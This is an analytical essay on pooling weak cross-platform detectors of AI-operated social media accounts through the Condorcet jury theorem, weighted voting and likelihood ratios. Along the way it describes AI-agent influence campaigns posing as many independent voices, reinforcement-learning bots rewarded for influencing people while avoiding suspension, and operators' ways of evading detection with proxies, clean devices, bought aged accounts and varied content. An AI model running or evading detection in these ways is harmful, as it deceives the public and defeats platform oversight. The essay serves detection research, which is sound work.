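# Pooling weak detectors of AI-operated accounts across platforms: what the Condorcet jury theorem supports and what a common operator breaks

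## The argument for pooling, and what exactly is pooled

An AI-operated account is a social media account for which an AI system produces most of the posts and replies, regardless of who set it up. Its operator is the person, group or system that controls it, and one operator can control many accounts on several platforms. Platforms have reason to look for these accounts because a few hundred can make one operator's opinion look like a crowd's. But platforms can often do little better than guess whether a given account is AI-operated.

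The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, says that under certain conditions the majority of many mediocre judges is almost certainly right. This seems to support pooling weak detectors. If an operator runs accounts on nine platforms, and each platform can make only a weak guess about the account it hosts, a majority vote across the nine may give a reliable answer, but only if the theorem's conditions hold.

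### Operators with many accounts

In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into fake accounts run by AI agents, programs that operate software and carry out tasks without constant prompting. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms built agents from Chinese open-source models, and hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages.

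One of the firms was IntelEye, of Tel Aviv. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, and that only about 1,000 were operational. According to the investigation, the accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research.

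In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of approximately 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts", of which 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar, in *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, noted that X gave no further detail about the operators or what the other accounts were doing. Some of the posts carried AI-generated cartoons, but X did not say that an AI system ran the accounts. The 200,000 figure is therefore best read as a sign of how many accounts one operation can hold, not as a count of AI-operated accounts.

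What researchers fear is something more capable than either case. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates toward common goals while varying its tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's responses,
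4. needs very little human oversight, and
5. can deploy across platforms.

This definition is demanding, and the published facts about IntelEye do not settle whether its accounts met it. The accounts ran with a good deal of autonomy, but it is unclear whether they kept memories or adapted to replies. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, states that the company had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale. The Times investigation came out a month later, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Meta identified some form of generative AI in every influence network it described in the report, so simpler uses of AI were already routine.

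For pooling, the second and fifth parts of the definition matter most. An operator exposes itself to several detectors by working across platforms, but gives each of them less evidence by varying its tone and content.

### What a single platform can see

An account may have written very little for a detector to judge. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for X's 200 data-centre accounts in an archive of suspended ones. He searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 had no engagement. With so few posts, mostly links to news stories, there is little evidence for deciding whether a person or a machine wrote them. Dormant accounts offer even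 less, because they have no recent writing to judge. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that an operation in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably for later use.

A detector may work well when an account has written a lot. Older methods of detecting coordinated accounts flag those that behave too much alike to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI personas can avoid such similarity with realistic avatars, slang that fits the context and irregular posting times.

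Platforms have evidence besides the text, such as IP addresses, login patterns and device information, and this evidence can be strong. Meta credits behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis for finding the networks in its report, and concludes that behavioural detection remains effective. That conclusion deserves some caution because it rests only on the networks Meta caught. Operators also work to weaken these signals. One Iranian network, whose Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers, connected only through American and Canadian proxy or hosting addresses. Another used clean devices to reduce the technical overlap between its accounts. Platforms therefore have only weak evidence about many accounts, though not all, and the argument for pooling applies to the accounts where the evidence is weak.

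However skilled its staff, a company also has a limited view of what happens outside its own platform. Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing platform takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (2026) that platforms could see technical signals inside the spaces they controlled, while outside researchers could see across platforms. The data-centre accounts are an example. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that at least two of the images X published had already appeared in an OpenAI report in June, nearly three months earlier. OpenAI had seen people use its chatbot to produce such material, and X had seen accounts post it. In an earlier case, the Stanford group found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, 81 of them linked to China.

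Operators routinely move between platforms. The Record reported on an Iranian operation that began on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta removed about 300 of its accounts and pages late that year. If X had suspicions about the operation's accounts in 2024, they would have been useful to Meta a year later. A theory of pooling should let us work out how useful.

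### Verdicts and their errors

A detector is any person or program that judges whether an account is human or machine. Its yes-or-no answer about one account is a verdict. A false positive is a human judged to be a machine, and a false negative is a machine judged to be human. False negatives leave the operator's accounts active, while false positives can cause real people to lose their accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people may accuse one another of being bots to discredit them.

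A detector's competence is the probability that its verdict is correct, and this figure is meaningful only for a specified set of cases. If 95% of accounts are human, a program that calls every account human is 95% accurate overall, but it is useless because it misses every AI-operated account.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 60% of AI-operated accounts and 60% of human ones. We run it on 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are AI-operated. (For comparison, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025, though a fake account need not be AI-operated.) On average, the detector flags 30 of the 50 AI-operated accounts and 380 of the 950 human ones. Only 30 of its 410 flags are correct, so a flag raises the probability that an account is AI-operated from 5% to about 7%. That is some evidence, but too weak to justify suspending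 the account.

### Four things called pooling

Pooling means combining several verdicts or scores into one judgement. People use the word for at least four procedures, and the theorem bears on them differently.

*Several detectors judge one account.* A platform might run three programs on the same account and take the majority verdict. The verdicts certainly concern the same thing, since there is only one account. But the same misleading text may cause all three programs to err, particularly if their makers trained them on similar data.

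*One detector judges many posts of one account.* The platform adds up evidence over time. More posts reduce the effect of accidents, such as one oddly phrased reply, but they don't correct errors the detector tends to repeat from post to post. The accounts Linvill found would also have supplied only two or three posts each.

Cross-platform pooling, the main subject of what follows, combines one verdict from each platform on its own account, where the accounts seem to share an operator. The verdicts are based on different accounts and possibly different technical data, so they look like separate pieces of evidence. But someone first has to establish that the accounts belong together. The evidence for this step, called linking, can be as uncertain as the verdicts themselves.

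*A detector judges many unrelated accounts.* Pooling its verdicts can show how common AI-operated accounts are, but reveals almost nothing about any one account. In the example above, the detector flagged 41% of all accounts. It would have flagged 40% if none were AI-operated and 60% if all were. The observed 41% is one twentieth of the way from 40% to 60%, which gives the true share of 5%. With only 1,000 accounts, chance variation could easily hide a difference of one percentage point, but with a million it would not. A majority vote would be pointless here, because the fact that most verdicts are "human" has no bearing on whether a particular account is AI-operated.

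### The argument

For cross-platform pooling, the case runs as follows.

1. Each verdict is better than chance: it is more likely to be right than wrong about the account it concerns.
2. The verdicts are independent. More exactly, they are conditionally independent: once the true label of the accounts is known, one verdict carries no information about another.
3. All the accounts have the same true label. Either all of them are AI-operated or none is.
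4. Therefore a majority of enough verdicts is almost surely right about that label.

The conclusion follows once the premises require the verdicts to beat chance by some fixed margin, however small, so anyone who doubts it has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 requires a detector to do better than chance on the accounts this operator runs. Doing better than chance on a large test set shows only that the detector meets the premise on average. If the operator has found a way of writing that usually fools detectors, the detectors' accuracy on everyone else's accounts does not satisfy the premise.

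A common operator does not guarantee a common label, so premise 3 can fail even though it looks like the safest of the three. Meta removed an Israel-based network, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, that also had a presence on TikTok and X. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that boosted engagement on the network's main accounts. The commenting accounts fit the definition of AI-operated. The main accounts, which posed as local news outlets and activists, may or may not. A vote that mixes the two sorts of account has no single right answer to converge on. The premise can also hold for human accounts. If one person posts by hand on nine platforms, all nine accounts are human, and a wrong majority would mislabel every one of them as AI-operated.

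Premise 2 is likely to cause the most trouble. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the wisdom of crowds depends critically on independent judgements, and that a swarm undermines it by posing as many separate voices. They are writing about citizens reading a feed, but detectors can have a similar problem. If one operator uses the same model and instructions for all its accounts, whatever deceives one platform's detector may well deceive the others. This puts premises 2 and 3 in tension. The best reason to think that the accounts share a label is that one operator runs them, and that is also a reason to expect the detectors to be wrong together.

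In this example, one operator runs nine AI-operated accounts, one on each of nine platforms. Each platform judges its own account once, with a detector that is right 60% of the time for both AI-operated and human-operated accounts. On average, 5.4 of the nine verdicts will be correct. If the verdicts are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time, which is better than any single platform but still far from certain. With 99 accounts on 99 platforms, the figure would be about 98%.

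Those gains depend on how the 60% comes about. Each platform might have a 60% chance of catching this operator, whatever the other platforms conclude. Or the 60% might be an average over many operators, some caught by nearly every platform and others missed by nearly every platform. Average accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

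## What Condorcet's theorem proves

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the theorem in 1785, in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. He wanted to know when the majority of a court or an assembly is likely to be right. His result was forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Condorcet's text does not follow modern mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, so the version in use today is a later restatement.

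In modern form, the theorem concerns an odd number n of verdicts on accounts that share one true label. Each verdict is correct with the same probability p, and whether one is correct has no bearing on whether the others are. The probability that most of them are correct is then

Pₙ = Σ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of correct verdicts, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n verdicts are correct. For each choice, pʰ is the probability that those h verdicts are all correct, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability that the other n − h are all wrong.

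If p lies between 1/2 and 1, Pₙ rises as n grows and tends to 1. If p is below 1/2, Pₙ falls as n grows and tends to 0. If p is exactly 1/2, Pₙ is 1/2 for every n.

Take the earlier example of nine platforms with 60% detectors. The probability of exactly five correct verdicts is 126 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴, or 25.1%. Six correct verdicts have the same probability, and seven, eight and nine have probabilities of 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%. Together these make 73.3%, which is where the earlier figure of 73% comes from. The same calculation for other cases gives:

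| Accuracy of one verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | about 2% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 52.5% | about 58% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | about 98% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% | over 99.9% |

The top row shows the theorem in reverse, where pooling lowers accuracy because each detector is right less than half the time. If an operator's accounts fool each detector 60% of the time, a single platform judges its account correctly in 40% of cases, but a majority of nine platforms does so in only 26.7%.

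The detectors in the 51% row are better than chance, as the theorem requires, but it would take more than 10,000 of them to reach the 98% accuracy that 101 detectors reach at 60%. No operator has accounts on that many platforms, so being only slightly better than chance is not enough to reach that accuracy in practice.

### Growing reliability and infallibility

The theorem has two conclusions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call them growing reliability (a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one) and infallibility (the probability that the group is right approaches 1 as the group grows without limit). They have different proofs, and either can hold without the other.

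Adding two independent verdicts to a first, when each is right 60% of the time, makes the majority more reliable because the new verdicts correct more errors than they introduce. They change the outcome only if both oppose the first verdict. They correct a wrong first verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.36, or 14.4%, and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.16, or 9.6%. The net gain of 4.8 points raises reliability from 60% to 64.8%.

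The same reasoning works at any size, because two extra verdicts can only matter when the existing ones are within one vote of a tie. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give a formula for the step from n to n + 2 verdicts. It simplifies to a gain of

C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ² × (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative exactly when p is below 1/2, so extra verdicts always help when p is above 1/2 and always hurt when it is below. The gains shrink as verdicts are added. When p is 60%, going from one verdict to three raises the majority's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and going from seven to nine raises it by 2.3.

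Infallibility follows from the law of large numbers. When many independent detectors are equally accurate, the share of correct verdicts settles close to the accuracy of each detector. At 60% accuracy, the expected share is 60% for any number of detectors, and the majority is wrong only if the actual share falls below 50%. With nine verdicts, the share has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a drop of ten points is common. The standard deviation falls to about 5 points with 101 verdicts and about 1.5 with 1,001.

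Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its expected value, turns this into a proof. The probability of a wrong majority is at most p(1 − p) / [n(p − 1/2)²]. For p = 0.6 that is 24/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The bound is crude, since it allows a 24% chance of error at 101 verdicts when the true figure is about 2%, but it is enough to establish the limit.

Dietrich and Spiekermann think infallibility is false in almost every real application, because many judges usually share some causes of their errors (discussed below). They think growing reliability better expresses the wisdom of crowds. Cross-platform pooling also involves too few platforms for infallibility to be relevant. The networks in the New York Times investigation worked on only four. Even if every premise held, four pooled verdicts, each 60% reliable, would be right only 64.8% of the time.

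That is also the figure for three verdicts, because if a coin toss settles ties, an even number of equally good verdicts is exactly as reliable as the odd number just below it. The fourth platform can affect the result only by turning a 2–1 majority into a tie, and it does this to correct and incorrect majorities equally often. It can improve accuracy only under a rule that does more than count votes.

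### When some detectors are better than others

Detectors on real platforms will not be equally good. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that the probability of a correct majority verdict still approaches 1 as detectors are added, provided their average competence stays above 1/2. Some detectors can even be worse than a coin flip. By the law of large numbers, chance variation in the share of correct verdicts still shrinks as the number of detectors grows, so the share settles near the average competence.

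The average competence has to stay above 1/2 by a fixed amount, though. Suppose a series of detectors has competences of 60%, 55%, 52.5% and so on, each half as far above 50% as the one before. The majority of the first three is right 58.7% of the time, which is worse than the first detector alone. As more detectors are added, the majority's accuracy falls towards 50%, because the expected number of correct votes never exceeds half the total by more than a fifth of a vote, while the random variation in the count keeps growing. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit this kind of counterexample to a 1998 paper by Jacob Paroush.

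In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the members' average competence is above one half. Owen and colleagues give the example of three judges with competences of 100%, 28% and 28%. Their average is 52%, but a majority of them is right only 48.2% of the time, because the two poor judges outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong. An average accuracy slightly above one half would therefore not guarantee that a majority of three platforms is right more than half the time.

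When detectors differ in accuracy, adding more of them can make the majority less reliable. Suppose one platform has a 90% detector and adds the votes of two other platforms' detectors, each 60% accurate. The majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, almost eleven points less than the first detector alone. Adding two detectors helps only if the product of their odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceeds the odds of the existing detector. A 90% detector has odds of 9 to 1, so two equally good additions would each need odds above 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. A 60% detector is much easier to improve on, and adding two 56% detectors would be enough. Grofman and colleagues state the general point in the title of one of their theorems, "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers".

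A platform whose own detector is 60% accurate gains from the same vote, since the majority is 79.2% accurate. The majority also beats the 70% expected from picking one of the three detectors at random. (*A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) examines when a majority of unequal but better-than-chance jurors beats a randomly chosen one.) So if every platform adopts the majority verdict, those with weak detectors gain, and the one with the strongest may lose. That platform therefore has a reason to stay out, unless the vote takes account of its better evidence.

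### Weighting the verdicts

The remedy is to give better detectors more votes. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked which decision rule is best for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right choice. For independent verdicts, the answer is a weighted majority in which a detector with competence p has the weight

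w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The logarithm comes from Bayes' theorem. Suppose an account is initially as likely to be AI-operated as human. A detector that is right 60% of the time for both kinds of account is 1.5 times as likely to return "machine" for an AI-operated account as for a human one, so a "machine" verdict multiplies the odds that the account is AI-operated by 1.5. A "machine" verdict from an 80% detector multiplies them by 4. If the verdicts are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the addition that a weighted vote performs. The rule maximises the chance of a correct decision if the two labels are equally likely at the start and both kinds of error are equally bad. If not, the weights stay the same but the threshold for a "machine" decision moves.

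With one 80% detector and three 60% detectors, the best rule is to follow the strong detector every time, which gives 80% accuracy. Even if all three weak detectors disagree with it, they multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is less than the strong detector's factor of 4. An unweighted majority, with a coin toss for ties, is only 72% accurate. A fourth weak detector would change the best rule, because all four together would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, enough to outweigh the strong one. But all four would rarely disagree with it at once, and accuracy would rise only from 80% to 80.5%.

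Weak detectors are more useful as tie-breakers than as equal voters. Shapley and Grofman (1984) arrived at the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, and found that pattern-recognition researchers had known them earlier. They give the example of a group whose five members are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best two alone, so equal votes again do harm. With the proper weights, the best two decide when they agree, and the other three decide by majority vote when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time.

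If the detectors are roughly equally competent, the weights make no difference. With competences of 70%, 65% and 60%, for example, no detector outweighs the other two together, so the weighted rule gives the same result as a simple majority. If a 55% detector replaces the 65% one, the 70% detector should decide alone. Weighting matters most when one platform has a kind of evidence that the others lack, such as login records that tie an account to a known operation.

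The formula also covers detectors that are worse than chance. If a detector is right 40% of the time, p/(1 − p) is less than 1 and its logarithm is negative, so the detector's verdict counts in reverse. This detector is as informative as one that is right 60% of the time, provided we know which of the two it is.

That proviso applies to every weight. Computing a weight requires knowing the detector's competence on the accounts in question, and platforms often won't know an account's true label even after acting against it. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate competence without true labels by scoring each judge on how often it agrees with the majority, which they compare to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. This works if the verdicts are independent and the majority is usually right. If several detectors make the same mistakes, they will often agree with one another,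 and the method will give them extra weight as a result.

### Why independent platforms disagree

Suppose nine platforms compare notes on one operator, and the result is five verdicts of "machine" and four of "human". It would be natural to conclude that pooling has failed and that the detectors are no good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show why that would be a mistake. They count a vote as visibly split if each side has at least two votes, and ask how often this happens when all of Condorcet's conditions hold. For n verdicts the probability is

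1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹(np + 1 − p) − pⁿ⁻¹(n(1 − p) + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one verdict is right and that at most one is wrong. For nine verdicts, each with a 60% chance of being right, the formula gives a 92.6% chance that at least two are right and at least two are wrong. Near-agreement is therefore uncommon even when the detectors are working as expected.

Adding detectors makes both a correct majority and a split vote more likely. With six detectors at 60% accuracy, a split is already more likely than a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 detectors. Sasahara and colleagues prove that it happens at some group size for every accuracy below 80%, but never at 80% or above. Even with 20 verdicts at 90% accuracy, when the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, the vote is visibly split in about 61% of cases. As the group grows,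 the minority's share tends to 1 − p, where p is each detector's accuracy, so about four in ten detectors in a very large group with 60% accuracy will still dissent.

The size of the majority does matter for how far to trust it. If 14 detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. The general formula, which goes back to Condorcet, is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where d is the margin between the two sides. For the nine platforms at 60% it gives the following:

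| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–4 | 41.8% | 60.0% |
| 6–3 | 32.5% | 77.1% |
| 7–2 | 18.2% | 88.4% |
| 8–1 | 6.4% | 94.5% |
| 9–0 | 1.0% | 97.5% |

The overall 73.3% is the average of the last column, weighted by how often each vote occurs. A 5–4 vote is no stronger evidence than a single verdict, because four votes on each side cancel and leave one. The platforms would therefore be right to act more cautiously on a 5–4 vote than on an 8–1 vote, though a narrow vote is not a sign of malfunction.

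The formula depends only on the margin, not on the total number of votes. A 3–0 vote among three platforms is exactly as strong as evidence as a 6–3 vote among nine. List (2004) gives a more extreme example in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, where a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 because its margin is 14. He adds that once we know which label the majority chose, the probability that it is right also depends on how common that kind of account is, and that the total number of votes does matter if detectors are better at recognising one kind of account than the other.

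List's example also has a practical difficulty. A thousand independent detectors at 60% accuracy should produce 600 correct verdicts, give or take about 15. A vote of 507 to 493 would be so improbable that anyone who saw it should doubt the 60% figure before trusting the majority. The margin is therefore a good guide only when there is already good reason to believe the figure for p.

Too much agreement can also be a warning. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent judges would, after allowing for easy cases and unequal accuracy. If the panel splits less often, they would take that as evidence that its verdicts depend on one another.

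Counting how often the detectors split cannot show whether they are right more often than wrong, because the formula for a visible split gives the same result when p and 1 − p are swapped. Nine detectors that are each right 40% of the time produce 5–4, 6–3 and unanimous votes exactly as often as nine that are each right 60% of the time, but the unanimous votes of the less accurate group are wrong 97.5% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, a platform needs some accounts whose true labels it already knows.

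## Whether the detectors are better than chance

The first premise requires each verdict to be more likely right than wrong about the account it concerns. A detector can have high overall accuracy without meeting this requirement. If 2% of accounts are AI-operated, a program that calls every account human is 98% accurate, but it misses every AI-operated account, and so does a majority vote of nine copies of it.

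### Competence on each kind of account

Judging a detector requires two probabilities: a, that it labels an AI-operated account as AI-operated, and h, that it labels a human account as human. The program above labels every account human, so its a is 0 and its h is 1. Condorcet's theorem applies to the two kinds of account separately. As the number of independent verdicts grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 for AI-operated accounts only if a is above 1/2, and for human accounts only if h is above 1/2.

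A verdict can carry information without meeting both conditions, as long as it comes out "machine" more often for machines than for humans, which means that a + h must exceed 1. For example, a cautious detector that flags 30% of AI-operated accounts and 10% of human ones is informative. But a majority of nine such detectors, voting independently, would catch only about 10% of the machines, and a larger panel would catch even fewer. Acting when at least two of the nine flag an account would work much better, catching 80% of the machines while flagging 23% of the humans.

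### How well people do

In each of two experiments from 2024, people were right 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) ran the first, *LLMs Among Us*, on their own version of the social network Mastodon, where students discussed world politics with 30 AI-operated accounts running on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. After each of three four-day rounds, the students ticked the accounts they took for bots, and 26 of them filled in a total of 36 forms. They knew that bots were present but not how many. The students also had to play personas written in the same way as the bots' instructions, which may have made them look less human than usual.

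The students had some ability to tell bots from humans, even though their accuracy was only 42%. The paper also gives accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the figure called a above) for each language model. Together these figures imply that about 71% of the judged accounts were bots, and that the students ticked about 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans. A bot was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to be ticked as a human. The students' accuracy was below one half because they ticked few accounts in a sample that was mostly bots.

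In the second experiment of *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 people each read two threads from the first experiment, with five replies per thread, and clicked on the replies that seemed to come from bots. They judged single posts and could not interact. Accuracy was again 42%, and the most common error was again to take a bot for a human (49%, against 55% in the first experiment). Only 54 people got all five replies right in one of their threads, when coin tosses would have produced about 66. Bots had written 85% of the posts in the pool, so a reluctance to answer "bot" probably lowered this score too.

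The language models in both experiments date from 2023, so the results are out of date. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, used somewhat newer models. They showed 203 people pairs of Reddit conversations, one real and one machine-written, and asked which was human. People chose correctly 61% of the time overall, 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B. Choosing within a pair is easier than judging items one at a time, as a platform must, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is human. Under the standard signal detection model, 61% on pairs corresponds to about 58% on single items.

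The study closest to an ordinary online conversation is less encouraging. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents in groups of three that worked on a task by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgements of their teammates. They judged 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the humans to be AI, a gap small enough to be chance. Among the definite answers (leaving out "not sure"), 54% were correct, which is lower than the 56% they would have scored by calling every teammate human.

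The chats contained evidence of which participant was the AI agent, since a statistical model using features of the dialogue picked it out in 95% of the groups of two humans and one agent. People relied on the wrong cues, tending to take a conversational style as a sign of a human when in these groups it was a strong sign of an AI agent. The model had the advantage of learning from other groups with the same kinds of agent, so its success does not show that it would recognise somebody else's agents.

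The best human result I would put beside these comes from pooling people's reports of suspected bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 recruits, 86 of whom took an active part. A reinforcement-learning system controlled the bots, gaining reward for influencing people and losing it when the platform suspended a bot. Weighting each participant's reports by that person's skill gave 64.5% accuracy, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers measured skill in the same experiment. Counting every reported account as a bot gave 58.4%.

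The published figures allow a comparison by class:

| Study | AI-operated accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radivojevic and colleagues, Mastodon experiment | 23% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | 32% | 28% | 1.15 |
| La Gatta and colleagues, weighted reports | 51% | 23% | 2.2 |

Only the last row has *a* above 1/2, by a small margin, and that row already combines many people's reports. A majority vote among individual people would judge nearly every AI-operated account to be human. With the figures from the group chats, lowering the share of votes needed to flag an account could in principle make the vote reliable, but it would take about 1,300 independent judges to be right 95% of the time about each kind of account.

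### How automated detectors do on unfamiliar operators

Reported scores for programs are much higher. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that combines profile details, activity patterns and the output of two programs for recognising AI-written text. It scored 98.46% on one dataset of accounts driven by language models and 97.50% on another. If these figures are taken at face value, pooling could improve detection only slightly.

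But TRACE-Bot was trained on hundreds of accounts from the same operators as the AI-operated accounts in each test. The researchers split each dataset at random, with 60% of the accounts for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The AI-operated accounts in the first dataset, Fox8-23, come from the fox8 botnet on Twitter, and the second dataset, BotSim-24, comes from a single simulation. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from four older collections, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

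The results of removing parts of the detector make me more suspicious. Using only profile data, which includes the account's creation date, TRACE-Bot matched the full version on Fox8-23 and beat it on BotSim-24, where it reached 99%. Using only posts, it reached 82% on Fox8-23 and 80% on BotSim-24. The bot and human accounts in these datasets differ mostly in their profiles, and a new operator could fill in profiles differently.

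An established test for this is to "leave one botnet out". In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) collected more than 1.5 million Twitter bots of some 20 kinds, trained a classifier on all kinds but one, and tested it on the one left out. A classifier with over 97% accuracy on familiar kinds caught fewer than 1% of the bots in some unfamiliar ones. These were mostly simple scripted bots from before language models, so the exact numbers are out of date, but detectors still need to be tested on kinds of bots they weren't trained on. *TRACE-Bot* reports no such test. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly argues that random sampling inflates the field's benchmark scores, and that researchers should train on older data and test on newer, or train on X and test on Mastodon.

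La Gatta and colleagues come close to that kind of test. They took two existing detectors, trained each on three older public datasets, and ran them on the accounts from their experiment. They also prompted four language models to do the same job. Accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 55.8%. One of the detectors flagged every account and so scored 51.3%, the share of bots in the test. When the researchers retrained four of the detectors on labelled accounts from the same campaigns, accuracy rose to between 60% and 72%, so the detectors could learn to recognise these bots but needed examples first.

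Some kinds of evidence may carry over to new operators better than others. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two classifiers on 2,432 older Twitter accounts. One used account age, follower counts and similar history, and the other used the text of a profile and a post. The history classifier had an AUC of 0.977 and the text classifier 0.830, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, and 0.5 is chance. Rewriting the bots' posts to look more human lowered the text classifier's AUC by about six points and left the history classifier's almost unchanged.

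That is a limited reason to prefer history. Nearly half the humans in the sample had verified accounts, against 1% of the bots, which makes the task unusually easy. Operators can also buy old accounts, as Katyal acknowledges, and IntelEye said it had bought 10,000.

The evidence so far supports a competence well above one half for operators whose accounts a detector was trained on. For unfamiliar operators, it supports a competence anywhere from near zero to moderately good. Averaging over operators, which the next section discusses, hides this difference.

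### When few accounts are AI-operated

This example assumes that the first premise is fully met. Each detector is right 60% of the time about AI-operated accounts and 60% about human-operated ones, and the verdicts are independent. Each suspected person or system has nine accounts, one per platform. In 2% of these sets, all nine accounts are AI-operated, and in the rest all nine are human-operated.

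A single "machine" verdict raises the probability of a machine only from 2% to 3%. A majority of nine verdicts is right 73.3% of the time for both humans and machines, but a majority for "machine" raises the probability only to 5.3%, so about 19 in 20 of the sets it flags would belong to humans.

Even a unanimous "machine" vote doesn't settle whether a set belongs to a machine or a human. Among a million sets, about 202 of the 20,000 machines would get nine "machine" verdicts, but so would about 257 of the 980,000 humans, so the probability that a unanimous vote is correct is only 44%. A platform that acted only on unanimous votes would also miss about 99% of the machines.

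The majority is a poor summary because it ignores both the margin of the vote and the rarity of machines. The right measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times as probable the observed verdicts are if the accounts are AI-operated than if they are human. For one "machine" verdict it is a/(1 − h), and for one "human" verdict it is (1 − a)/h. For independent verdicts the ratios multiply, as in the weighted vote, and

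odds after the verdicts = odds before the verdicts × likelihood ratio.

Assume that each detector correctly classifies 60% of machine-operated accounts and 60% of human ones, and that their errors are independent. Each "machine" verdict then multiplies the odds that an account is machine-operated by 1.5, and each "human" verdict cancels one "machine" verdict. A 5–4 vote for "machine" therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, a 7–2 vote by 7.6 and a 9–0 vote by 38. With 2% of accounts machine-operated, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the votes have to multiply them by more than 49 before the account is more likely to be machine-operated than human. That takes a margin of ten votes, which is impossible with nine platforms.

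The ratio also shows the value of a detector that a majority vote would waste. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of AI-operated accounts but flags just 1% of humans. It falls far short of Condorcet's condition because it misses four in five AI-operated accounts. Yet its "machine" verdict has a ratio of 20, which makes it stronger evidence than seven unanimous "machine" verdicts from the 60% detectors. Its "human" verdict, with a ratio of about 0.8, is very weak evidence. A rule that counts both verdicts equally ignores this difference.

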